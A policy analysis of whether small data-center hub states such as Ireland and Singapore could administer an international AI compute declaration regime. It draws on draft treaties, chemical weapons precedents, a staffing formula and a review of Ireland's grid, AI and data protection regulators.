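# Can small data-center hub states run a compute declaration regime?

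## What a compute declaration regime asks of the host state

Under a compute declaration regime, companies report their large clusters of AI chips to a government, which reports them to an international body. Several proposed AI treaties include one. Training the most capable AI systems takes enormous amounts of computation, and the chips that supply it are expensive, specialized and made by a few firms, so inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can track software or research. The treaty proposals mostly focus on the United States and China, but a good deal of the hardware is in Ireland, Singapore, the Malaysian state of Johor and the Gulf. The governments there would have to collect the declarations, check them and pass them on. Where a host government is unable or unwilling to do this, the regime would have a gap in its coverage.

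### Terms and units

Compute means the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. A compute cluster is a set of AI chips linked closely enough to work on one task. The operator is the company that runs the cluster. It may rent the building from one firm and the chips from another, so the name on the building doesn't reliably show who must make the declaration.

Treaty drafters measure a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each a single addition or multiplication, and measure hardware by how many it can perform per second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, the speed of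 a single Nvidia H100 chip.

Planners and grid companies use a third unit, megawatts of IT load, which is the electrical power for computing equipment, excluding cooling and lighting. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw about 7 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers. A government can use grid records to find sites to check, but it can't work out how many AI chips a site has from its IT load, because 7 megawatts could be powering only ordinary web servers.

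### What exists and what people have proposed

As far as public reporting shows, no compute declaration treaty is in force and no governments are negotiating one. The nearest thing is the US-China dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, which the White House announced in September 2026 (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides aimed to share methods for testing advanced models and open a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, he added that they wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should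 involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Declaring chips is not among the aims Bessent listed. A less detailed report says the two countries also agreed on "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026), but it should count for little until the terms are published.

The regime exists only in proposals, and some give a host state much more to act on than others. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop and regulating those above 10²¹. States would "self-report the amount and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware" to international authorities. The paper does not define a large concentration and leaves the agency that would verify compliance to later negotiations, so an official in Dublin or Kuala Lumpur could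 not write a reporting rule from it.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, proposed a milder scheme for Italy's G7 presidency in *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*. Under its Global Compute Registry, anyone with a large cluster in a member state would report the cluster's location and capacity to a new international consortium. Owners would also check users' identities, much as banks check their customers', and report who uses the cluster, for what purpose, and any change of possession. CFG cited the reporting duties in a 2023 US executive order as a precedent, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. CFG wrote little about the state's role between owner and registry, but an international consortium cannot fine a company, so each member state would still need its own law.

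Another proposal in this literature would bar states without a certified system for regulating frontier AI from importing advanced chips. Because a hub's business is hosting those chips, the ban would probably give it a stronger reason to build a competent authority than any other incentive on offer.

The MIRI draft is the most demanding of these texts and by far the most detailed. Its purpose is to halt progress towards superintelligence, under a coalition led by the United States and China. Parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and submit runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ for approval. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist. Their text is still the best available guide to a host's workload because it includes deadlines and numbers.

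### One declaration, from operator to treaty body

Suppose Ireland has joined the MIRI agreement, and an American cloud company runs 2,000 H100-equivalents in a rented hall outside Dublin. The company first works out whether the agreement covers the cluster. It covers any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents whose chips sit in one place, share links faster than 25 gigabits per second or work on tasks together. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building are enough. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover some universities and start-ups as well as large cloud companies.

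Scher and colleagues chose that size because 16 H100s, running efficiently, need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, the 2,000 chips in Dublin would reach the prohibited level in about six days.

The company then files with the Irish national authority, the office that collects declarations and deals with the treaty body. Ireland compiles a register of all its covered clusters, giving the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It must send the register to the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates inspection, within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, and update it at least every 90 days. The technical body has to protect commercial secrets, but it also has to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered, so China would get any serial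 numbers Ireland declares for an American company's chips in Dublin.

A register that is up to 90 days old cannot rule out a forbidden run that takes six, so declaring is only the start. The host must also:

- give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and wait for the technical body's approval;
- accept continuous on-site checks of how operators use the chips in declared clusters;
- report any training run above 10²² FLOP before it begins, with its code and data, and admit the American and Chinese inspectors who must approve it in writing;
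- open a suspected site within 24 hours of a challenge inspection call, up to 20 times a year.

The deadlines are not quite consistent. The register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents is due on day 120. But Scher and colleagues, in an appendix on finding chips, expect authorities to be monitoring clusters above 10,000 on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and they allow two years to find the rest. A host that followed the appendix exactly could still file an incomplete register. This matters less for a hub with nearly all its capacity in a few very large data halls than for one with many universities and small firms.

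The draft's article on banned AI research requires each party to create or empower an agency and enact penalties. For clusters, the draft gives the state only a general duty to ensure that they are all in declared facilities. The state would need implementing legislation to bind the companies that operate them, and the draft has no model for such a statute. Many countries would also need legislation for the whistleblower provisions, because these void any contract term that stops an employee from reporting a hidden cluster.

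No article guarantees a state money, training or help with legal drafting to set up its authority. The members of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would pay for the technical body, and each government would pay for its own national authority. The appendix lets countries "optionally enlist external assistance" in locating clusters but does not specify who would provide it.

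Older arrangements against weapons of mass destruction went further. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and requires its parties to declare certain industrial plants and open them to inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects the plants and helps states write the laws they need. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, of 2004, requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. The Council's 1540 Committee passes states' requests for help to governments and organizations that offer it.

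### Why the host matters when the operator is foreign

The host government controls the land, the grid connection and the right of entry, so it can refuse a permit, ask the grid company who is drawing ten megawatts, and send an official into the facility. But the operator often answers to a second government. International law recognizes both governments' claims, because a state has jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its nationals abroad, including companies.

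Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often the two claims belong to different governments in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* In 2024 they searched for data center projects in 193 countries, using an AI search tool and then checking sources by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, together worth about $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the facility or provided cloud services there. Because few projects publish chip counts, they used investment value as a proxy for compute.

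| Nationality of operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of value, AI projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China (including projects in China) | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Host country, other than China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American firms run a minority of the projects, but those projects account for about half of the total value. Among projects whose operator Richardson and colleagues could identify, the American share of value rises to about 75%.

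These numbers are rough. The study's standard search prompt asked about "sovereign compute projects", which probably favors schemes that governments like to announce over ordinary commercial data centers. Data collection stopped in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction. The operators listed are not always the companies that would owe a declaration. Equinix, for example, mostly rents space to firms that bring their own machines. The study also did not set out to measure who owns the buildings or the chips. Even fairly large errors would not change the broad pattern that foreign firms run most of the valuable capacity with a known operator.

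That pattern suggests that the US government could bypass the host state by ordering American companies to declare their clusters wherever they are. Richardson and colleagues combine their 48% figure with an industry estimate that 54% of the world's compute capacity is on US soil, and calculate that the US could potentially reach 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76%, of the total. If that is right, cooperation from host states such as Ireland or Malaysia seems almost unnecessary.

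American authority over American firms is probably not enough. The paper expects that the United States would have to negotiate claims to such authority with the host countries. American orders would miss whatever American firms do not run, which could be as much as 52% of the value outside the United States. An order to a company also gives no inspector the right to enter a building abroad, and China seems unlikely to accept a treaty in which American companies report to the American government and no one else can check.

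Hosts also already have real power over these projects. In the same dataset, 30% of projects in Malaysia and 27% in Ireland have reports of setbacks, such as delays and cancellations, compared with 12% overall. Across all countries, the usual causes were political or regulatory trouble in the host country and shortages of money, energy, skilled people or chips. However, the samples for single countries are small, and being able to delay a building permit does not show that a government can audit a cluster.

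### The hubs, and what they would need

A hub state is a country or federal state that hosts far more data center capacity than its own economy uses. The four most discussed hub states are small in different ways.

- Ireland has between five and six million people, and its regulators are small beside the multinational companies they deal with.
- Singapore has about six million people and very little land. Its administration is not obviously weak at all.
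- Johor, with about four million people, is small as a level of government. It is one state in the Malaysian federation, and the federal government makes the treaties.
- In the Gulf the word fits the United Arab Emirates, with about 11 million people, better than Saudi Arabia, with more than 30 million. The doubt there is about the regulator, which may have to check a company that its own government backs.

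Population is thus a poor measure of whether a host state could run the regime, and implementation capacity is a better one. Implementation capacity has four parts: legal powers, staff, technical skill and information. Strength in one does little to make up for weakness in another.

The host state first needs legal powers. Without a statute, the Irish official in the example has no right to demand serial numbers, enter the hall or fine the company for a false return. The number of staff it needs depends on the threshold and on how much checking the treaty body does itself. It also needs someone with the technical skill to convert a mixture of chips into H100-equivalents and to judge whether two rooms of servers joined by a fast link are one cluster or two.

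Information may be the hardest thing for a hub to supply alone. Scher and colleagues rate methods a domestic authority could use to find clusters of different sizes. They rate electricity monitoring as somewhat useful for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but not for smaller ones. Sales records remain very useful down to 1,000 and of some use down to 16. A host's own power data therefore helps mainly with sites that are already hard to hide. To find smaller ones, the host needs sales records from chip makers and server firms, which are mostly abroad.

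Export licensing could fill part of that gap. A US rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips shipped to Singapore and Malaysia, among other countries, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. But the US government would hold the licence records, and the rule exempts US-headquartered companies, which run the largest known share of the hardware.

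## What a national authority would have to do, and with how many people

Once the host's parliament has passed a statute, an office has to administer it. Its work runs from finding the operators that must declare to looking for those that failed to. Chemical weapons authorities have done similar work since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. They collect declarations from private companies, pass them to the OPCW and escort its inspectors around the plants. Britain, Australia and Singapore publish enough about their authorities to show what the work involves, but little about how many people do it.

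### Finding the operators and checking their returns

The authority first has to work out who must file a declaration. The law needs to require every operator to come forward, but operators who have never heard of the requirement, such as a university department with three servers, will not do so. The authority therefore also needs the power to question people who may not have to declare anything themselves. Singapore's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2000* (Law Revision Commission, 2000) is a usable model, with separate sections on the information and records needed for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Director-General's power to seek information for declarations, and false or misleading statements.

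A national authority would have to question landlords, grid companies and server suppliers about compute. A landlord can name its tenants and their power allowances but usually doesn't know what chips they have. The tenants know, but they may have no office in the country. An authority that can question only landlords or only tenants will sometimes send its form to the wrong company.

Australia finds some of its declarants at the border. Importers of chemicals listed in the convention need a permit from the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO), and the most dangerous chemicals need a permit for each shipment, according to ASNO's *Annual Report 2023–24*. A similar permit for AI servers would give a hub a list of importers before anyone switched the machines on. It would miss chips already in the country, and it would help Ireland less than Singapore, because goods from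 elsewhere in the EU normally need no customs declaration. Finding declarants takes effort even in a mature regime. In August 2023, 26 years after the convention came into force, ASNO gave a presentation to Asian national authorities on identifying declarable industry.

Issuing the forms is mostly clerical. Companies in Britain fill in a partly completed declaration online and can view their earlier ones, according to the CWC UK National Authority's guide to the form, *Chemical Weapons Convention*. For compute, an engineer would first have to write the definitions, including which chips count and what makes two rooms one cluster. If the definitions are vague, honest companies will answer differently and the national total will mean little. Some companies might also split clusters on purpose to stay under the threshold. Between declarations, a hub that is filling new halls would also have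 to handle a stream of notices about chip movements under the MIRI draft treaty.

Next, officials compare each return with records that the operator did not write. The 2,000 H100s outside Dublin should draw about 1.4 megawatts, and the rest of the servers will add to that. If the meter for the hall shows 6 megawatts of IT load, officials should ask what the other machines are. Customs entries show roughly how many servers came in and who imported them. Planning files give the floor area, the electrical capacity and the opening date.

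A clerk can make most of these comparisons if the statute lets grid companies, customs officers and planners share their records with the authority. Otherwise, the authority has only the operator's return. Even if they do share them, a careful operator could file a false return that is consistent with all the records.

Trade records are more useful when two countries hold them. Under the chemical convention, the exporting and importing states both declare transfers of listed chemicals, and their figures often disagree. The OPCW held a pilot workshop on these discrepancies in South Korea in April 2024, with officials from 11 Asian countries and the World Customs Organization. ASNO presented its methods there and met separately with countries whose figures had not matched Australia's. A compute authority could compare chip records in the same way if the exporting country agreed to show it the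 sales records.

### Visiting sites and escorting inspectors

The authority needs a right of entry for both its own officers and foreign ones, and Singapore's statute has a section for each. According to Singapore Customs' *Inspections*, Singapore's officers visit a chemical plant before licensing it, to verify the application, and again later to check that it declared its activities accurately. On both visits they tell the plant how to prepare for an OPCW inspection.

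Inspectors can't check every chip when they visit a data hall. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that operators register their chips and that inspectors look for a random sample of them. If an operator has removed 5% of its declared chips, inspectors who pick 59 serial numbers at random from the declaration have a 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one missing. To catch a 1% shortfall with the same confidence, they need to pick about 300. The sample size hardly changes with the size of the cluster, so a hall with 100,000 chips requires about as many checks as a hall with 2,000.

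That procedure catches only chips that are on the list but no longer in the hall. To catch chips that the operator never declared, officers have to pick machines from the racks and look up their serial numbers in the return. They also need the floor plan to check for rooms they haven't been shown. Software can list serial numbers in seconds, but the operator controls the software, so an engineer should read at least some of them off the hardware. Officers also have to be able to tell an AI server from an ordinary one, because otherwise they can't check what the operator tells them.

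International inspections add to the national authority's work. When the OPCW schedules an inspection in Singapore, the authority notifies the plant, makes a preparatory visit and sends officers to accompany the inspectors. The officers act as intermediaries, protecting the plant's confidential information while making sure that Singapore meets its obligations. For most ordinary chemical plants, Singapore Customs lists at least 120 hours' notice and an inspection of no more than 24 hours. Plants handling more sensitive chemicals get at least 48 hours' notice and an inspection of up to 96 hours.

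A preparatory visit is feasible with 120 hours' notice, but hardly with the 24 hours that the MIRI draft allows for a challenge inspection. The host state would need officers on call with legal authority to enter a locked facility. If the company refused entry or no escort was available, the host state would be in breach.

### Protecting data, correcting errors and searching

A register of every large cluster in the country, with locations and serial numbers, would be valuable to thieves and foreign intelligence services, so the authority needs vetted staff, a secure system and a criminal penalty for leaks. Britain runs a secure online database for its declarants and sends their data to the OPCW through a dedicated encrypted exchange. In Singapore, OPCW inspectors return the plant's documents after an inspection. These precautions protect only the host's copy, not the copies that would go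 to the United States and China under the MIRI draft. A leak from the host's office would still matter, because companies that stopped trusting the office would disclose only what the law requires.

Errors in declarations are routine, and most are probably innocent. The authority must be able to demand corrections and penalize operators who don't make them. Australian officers inspected a Melbourne plant under the chemical weapons statute because it kept sending its reports late, and the reports then came on time, according to ASNO's *Output 1.5*. The authority therefore needs enough staff to make such visits as well as send reminders.

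The timetable for compute declarations is tighter than for chemical ones. States have 90 days after the end of the year to send the OPCW their main annual declaration, and Britain sent its declaration for 2024 on March 18, 2025. With the MIRI draft's quarterly updates, an error that takes three months to resolve would carry over into the next update.

The last job is to search for clusters that nobody declared. The host can look for unexplained power use, follow up customs records and take reports from whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart also list human intelligence and cyber operations, but those belong to intelligence agencies. A small hub may not have an agency with the skills or the will to investigate the country's largest investors.

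They doubt that a verification regime can rely on searching for secret data centers, because AI chips are too easy to hide among other computers. Searching might work if the regime only had to find sites with more than about 50,000 chips. Otherwise they would prefer to track chips from the factory onwards, since fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced ones. That helps with new chips, but millions of older ones are already in use with no central record of where they are, and a hub can't reconstruct their history alone.

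Unlike the other jobs, searching also has no natural end. An official can finish checking a return, but if a search finds nothing, there may have been nothing to find or the official may have looked in the wrong place.

### A staffing formula

A rough formula turns these jobs into a number of people:

staff = fixed core + (declaration hours + visit hours + inspection hours + search hours) / hours worked per person

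The fixed core is the staff the office needs regardless of the number of sites: a director, lawyers, security and database staff, and people to deal with the treaty body. Time spent correcting errors is counted in declaration hours.

Suppose, for illustration, that an authority has a core staff of 8 and that everyone else works 1,500 hours a year, or 200 days of seven and a half hours. Each of its 40 declared sites files four returns a year, and each return takes 12 hours to process. Each site also gets one visit a year, which takes 180 hours, enough for three officers to spend a week there and about 67 hours of preparation and report writing. Escorting international inspectors takes 2,500 hours a year. Searching takes another 3,000, the equivalent of two full-time staff.

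Two variations assume that a lower threshold brings in 400 sites. The authority still visits only 40 of them in the first variation and visits all of them in the second.

| | 40 sites, all visited | 400 sites, 40 visited | 400 sites, all visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration hours | 1,920 | 19,200 | 19,200 |
| Visit hours | 7,200 | 7,200 | 72,000 |
| Inspection hours | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
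| Search hours | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Total hours | 14,620 | 31,900 | 96,700 |
| Staff, including the core of 8 | about 18 | about 29 | about 72 |

With these inputs the formula reduces to:

staff = 11.7 + 0.032 × sites declared + 0.12 × sites visited

One visit takes as much staff time as handling almost four years of returns from the same site. The total number of staff therefore depends mainly on the threshold and the visit rate. Doubling the search effort would add only two people. Doubling the time per return would add about one person with 40 sites but nearly 13 with 400.

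Almost every input is a guess. Only the quarterly returns come from a treaty text, the MIRI draft. The 2,500 inspection hours would cover the 20 challenge inspections the draft allows, at 125 hours each, but nobody knows how many a given hub would receive. The site counts do not describe any real country, and well over 400 sites could be above a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. The 12 hours per return and 180 hours per visit have no direct precedent for data centers.

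The example also leaves out the continuous on-site checks that the MIRI draft requires. If cameras do most of the checking, as Scher and Thiergart suggest for tracking chips, and the treaty body monitors the images, the host may need few extra people. If the host had to keep one officer at each site day and night, each site would need 8,760 hours of work a year, or nearly six people, and 40 sites would need about 234. A negotiator for a small hub should probably settle who performs these checks before negotiating the rest of the formula.

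### Comparing the example with real authorities

The UK authority dealt with about 350 organizations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The department counted these declarations of past activity in 2025:

- 1 for the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents;
- 9 for the second tier, which includes ingredients of chemical weapons, and none for the third;
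- 66 for large-scale production of other organic chemicals;
- 253 for smaller quantities, which the UK reports to the OPCW only as national totals.

That makes 329 declarations, counting an organization twice if it declared in two categories. In the example, a compute authority with 40 sites would process 160 returns a year, about half as many as the British office, and one with 400 sites would process 1,600, almost five times as many. The British office also deals with mostly the same declarants each year, whereas a growing hub would keep adding new ones.

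The British figures also show the effect of lowering a threshold. Until 2003 the UK declared only activities above the convention's thresholds. In 2004 it began to report smaller quantities too, which added 281 declarations to the 167 above the thresholds and made the total about 2.7 times what it would otherwise have been. The extra declarations feed into an aggregate, so the OPCW does not receive a separate one for each small user. A compute regime could treat small clusters the same way, with a short annual return and no routine visit, although it would then know less about where the chips were.

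The chemical precedent differs most from the example in the number of visits. The UK received ten OPCW inspections in 2024 and five in 2025, three at industrial sites and two at the defense laboratory at Porton Down. Worldwide, the OPCW met its target of 200 industry inspections in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, so international inspectors see only a small fraction of declared plants in any year. A regime can therefore last for decades with far fewer international inspections in a country than the 20 a year that a single host might face under the MIRI draft. These figures leave out the national authority's own visits, however, so they aren't evidence that visiting every site yearly is excessive.

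The British annual report has no staff figure, and Singapore Customs' account of inspections doesn't give the number of sites, inspections or staff. That is unfortunate, because Singapore is the only one of the four hubs in this comparison. Australia publishes its staffing. ASNO had 31.5 full-time posts in June 2024, but they covered nuclear safeguards and the nuclear test ban as well as chemicals. One of the eight sections on its organization chart handles the chemical convention. An even split would put about four people there, though ASNO gives no separate number and its sections share lawyers, communications staff and leadership.

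In 2023–24 that office regulated about 300 permit holders, nuclear and chemical together. It declared past activities at 35 chemical facilities, made 24 outreach visits to chemical permit holders and escorted the OPCW to four sites. A rough test is to assume that all 300 filed two returns a year and that the illustrative hours apply. Returns would then take 7,200 hours, visits 4,320 and OPCW inspections 500. With a core of 8, the formula gives 16 people.

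The real figure is almost twice that, but the office also handles nuclear inspections, tracks uranium exports, trains officials in neighboring countries and is preparing to regulate nuclear-powered submarines. An outreach visit to a chemical importer surely takes less than 180 hours as well. The comparison suggests the formula is in the right range for an authority of this kind, but it is too loose to distinguish an office of 18 people from one of 12 or 25.

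The Australian inspections provide a slightly better check on one input, the 125 staff hours the example allows per inspection. The OPCW visited the four sites one after another over nine working days, from May 13 to May 23, 2024. If three officers accompanied the inspectors throughout, escorting them took about 50 staff hours per site. That would leave 75 hours for preparation and follow-up, which seems generous for a chemical plant and perhaps about right for a data center given a day's notice.

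The fixed core is the hardest part to test. The UK authority also reviews export applications, issues licences, helps to make policy and assists other countries, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *The UK Chemical Weapons Convention National Authority*. A compute authority with the same range of work might need more than eight people before it reviewed its first return. A small state could reduce that number by placing the authority inside an existing ministry or customs service, as Britain and Singapore have done.

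### Where the authority needs engineers

The authority needs careful clerks to send out forms, chase late ones, match addresses against planning permits and compare serial numbers with import records. The clerks also need access to those records, which is more a legal problem than a staffing one. The authority needs engineers to write the definitions, judge whether linked rooms form one cluster, sample chips on site and work out whether an odd power reading has an innocent explanation. International inspections need both clerks and engineers, because one officer has to keep the schedule and another has to understand what the inspectors are asking to see.

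Another guess is that engineers do half of the visit, inspection and search hours and a tenth of the work on returns. If so, the authority with 40 sites needs four or five engineers outside the core. With 400 sites and 40 visits, it needs five or six, although its total staff grows by eleven or twelve. With 400 sites and 400 visits, it needs about 27. A lower threshold therefore mainly adds clerks, while a higher visit rate adds engineers.

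Hiring engineers would probably be harder than finding the money. ASNO's salaries and running costs came to A$7.9 million in 2023–24, or about A$250,000 per post. At that rate an authority of 18 would cost A$4.5 million a year and one of 72 about A$18 million, which any of the four hubs could afford. Engineers who know AI clusters well enough to question an operator's account are hard to hire because the operators want the same people and can usually pay them more than a ministry can. A hub short of engineers could still have clerks process the returns and check records, and keep its few specialists for the largest sites and for returns that do not match the records.

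## Ireland's data centers and the bodies that regulate them

Ireland would start a compute register with good figures for electricity and almost none for chips. Data centers used 7,663 gigawatt-hours in 2025, according to the Central Statistics Office (CSO), an average of about 875 megawatts including cooling. That was 23% of the country's metered electricity, up from 5% in 2015. KPMG's *The value of data centres to Ireland* (2026) estimates that the country had 1,543 megawatts of installed IT capacity in 2024, spread over 72 buildings. About 32 of these were hyperscale sites, the very large kind that serve the big cloud companies. They held nearly nine-tenths of the capacity, so an inspector could cover most of it by visiting only those sites.

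Nobody publishes a figure for how much of this is AI compute. Even to calculate the electricity total, the CSO had to pick out data centers from about 2.6 million meters, with the help of name searches and industry reports, because the meter records don't label them. The *Data Centre Technical Assessment* (2026) from EirGrid, the national transmission grid operator, describes the fluctuating power demand of AI data centers as observed "in other countries". This is weak evidence that Ireland had no very large training cluster in May 2026, but clusters that only answer users' requests tend to draw power more steadily and could easily be there already.

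The uncertainty is large for the purposes of a treaty. A standard server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts. If such servers used just 1% of Ireland's IT capacity, the country would have about 12,000 H100s, six times as many as the hypothetical cluster outside Dublin. At 10%, it would have more than 120,000.

Data center growth may not make the chips easier to detect. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) puts contracted data center demand at 2 gigawatts, more than twice the present average draw, and treats greater Dublin as full. The west could take another 150 to 300 megawatts, but many substations there probably won't have capacity before the mid-2030s. Most new AI hardware in the next few years would therefore go into sites that already have a grid contract, either using spare capacity or replacing older servers. An operator that swaps cloud servers for AI servers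 within its contracted limit doesn't appear to need a new connection, so the grid operator may never learn of the change.

### Conditions on a grid connection

The energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), has the best record of making the data center industry accept conditions. In December 2025, after a moratorium on new data center connections, it published a new connection policy. *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026), a summary by the law firm Matheson, sets out the policy's three size classes. They are measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which for this purpose are close to megawatts.

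- Below 1 MVA, a data center is exempt.
- From 1 MVA to just under 10 MVA, it must have generation on site that can cover its full connection.
- From 10 MVA, it must provide generation or storage on site or nearby, with a separate meter, and that plant must sell into the wholesale market.

Everyone above 1 MVA must also meet 80% of annual demand from new Irish renewable projects within six years of switching on.

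EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026) requires a company seeking a connection to disclose its legal entity, the site's coordinates, the capacity it wants and the schedule for increasing it. The company must also provide proof of a planning application and computer models of how the load will behave, and its directors must sign declarations about the power supply. After the six years, the company must report its actual demand and renewable output annually. EirGrid can cut the connection's capacity if the company misses the renewable target, and can terminate the contract if it doesn't report. Developers may not split a large project to get into a lighter class.

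The decision contains most of what a declaration regime needs, including a threshold, a filing, regular updates, a rule against splitting and a penalty that no data center can ignore. Industry didn't strongly oppose it, and RTÉ reported that the American Chamber of Commerce Ireland welcomed the clarity it gave investors. The Irish Times' *New data centres may need additional electricity supply* (2025) reports that a survey requested by the CRU found potential demand for about 5.8 gigawatts more. The survey is weak evidence that the conditions are tolerable, because developers can express interest without committing to anything, but it does suggest that the conditions haven't driven all of them away.

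The policy doesn't collect the information a compute declaration would need, though. EirGrid doesn't require applications to describe chips, tenants or the type of computing. It does require a typical demand profile with any expected fluctuations, which might reveal a large training cluster, but the applicant writes the profile. In a rented hall, the landlord, not the tenant, may hold the connection. The exemption below 1 MVA could also cover a site with several hundred H100s, while the MIRI draft's threshold is 16.

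The policy also covers only applications made since December 12, 2025, so the 2 gigawatts already under contract mostly fall under older terms. EirGrid signs a confidentiality agreement with each applicant, so a compute authority would probably need a statute to obtain applicants' files. The rules may change because the High Court has allowed three environmental groups to challenge the policy, according to The Irish Times' *Environmental groups granted leave to challenge data centre policy* (2026).

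The CRU also does not seem eager to interpret its powers broadly. TechCentral.ie's *Even when it's not about data centres it's about data centres* reports that the CRU argued Ireland's climate law gave it no function to set connection policy beyond its existing ones. Given that narrow reading, the CRU is unlikely to start asking about chips without explicit authority from parliament.

### Planners, gas, statistics and the new AI Office

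Planning authorities are the first to see a project. Their files show who applied, where the building will stand and how big it will be, and EirGrid won't hold its compulsory first meeting with a developer until the developer has applied for planning permission. But planners approve the building, and the servers inside may change several times during its life. Objectors can also challenge a permission in court. Deegan reports in *High Court clears way for €1.6bn data centre plan for Co Clare* that the backers of the County Clare project could begin preparing the site only after the High Court dismissed such a challenge.

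Other bodies hold some of the relevant information but don't necessarily share it. The government told the Oireachtas (2023), the Irish parliament, that Gas Networks Ireland had contracts to connect 11 data centers to the gas grid but no information on those customers' electricity connections. The CSO's figures cover only mains electricity, so they would miss power that a site generates from gas. The CSO has in effect compiled a national list of data center meters, but Irish law restricts the data it collects to statistical use. A compute authority would therefore have to get the raw records from the electricity network company and repeat the search.

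Judging by its name, the new AI Office of Ireland looks like the natural home for a compute register. The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026, which President Catherine Connolly signed on July 21, 2026, establishes the office as an independent statutory body, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026). The department expected the office to be working by August 2. Its first chief executive, Paul Byrne, came from the Medical Council and previously held posts at the CRU. In August the minister approved a chairperson and six other board members, according to the department's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026). Neither announcement gives a staff number or a budget, so it is hard to say how much the office can do.

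Ireland chose to spread enforcement of the EU's AI Act among its existing regulators, which can issue notices, ban or seize products, impose fines and prosecute. The AI Office mainly coordinates. It is the regulators' link to Brussels and is supposed to give them central access to technical experts, who could also be useful to a compute authority if the office manages to recruit them.

Its legal powers are poorly suited to a compute declaration regime, however. The EU act regulates those who provide, deploy or import AI systems and models, and a company that only rents out machines may do none of these. The Irish statute adds no further duties. Developers of the largest models must report when training passes a compute threshold, but they report to the European Commission, which supervises such models for the whole EU. Neither law gives Irish authorities a general right to ask how many chips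 are in a building.

### The Data Protection Commission as a test

Ireland already has long experience regulating companies far larger than itself. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives each company that handles personal data across borders a lead authority, the regulator in the country of its main EU establishment. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok had their main EU establishments in Ireland, partly for tax reasons, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) became the lead regulator of much of the world's consumer internet on behalf of about 450 million people.

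The government funded the growth of the Data Protection Commission (DPC) from about 30 staff and a budget of about €2 million in 2014 to around 200 staff and about €26 million by 2023. Most of this growth came in the years just before and after the GDPR took effect, and the DPC made its large decisions later.

The procedure gives other countries a check on the lead authority. When the DPC finishes an inquiry, it sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the DPC rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. The board can bind the DPC by a two-thirds majority, and did so in several of the largest cases.

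| Case | Final decision | Fine | What happened to the DPC's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, openness about data use | September 2021 | €225 million | The DPC had proposed €30–50 million |
| Facebook and Instagram, advertising | January 2023 | €390 million | The board rejected the legal basis that the DPC had accepted and required higher fines |
| Facebook, data transfers to the US | May 2023 | €1.2 billion | The DPC had proposed to stop the transfers without a fine |
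| TikTok, data transfers to China | May 2025 | €530 million | No authority objected |

As of mid-2025, the DPC's two largest fines were those on Facebook, over data transfers, and on TikTok. Its third largest was a €405 million fine on Instagram in 2022 over children's data.

Critics said the DPC was too slow and too lenient. In 2021 the European Parliament called on the Commission to take legal action against Ireland over its enforcement. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) reported the same year that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. The DPC disputed its critics' counting method. It also argued that inquiries into large companies need fair procedures that will survive an appeal, and that it settled many complaints without a formal decision.

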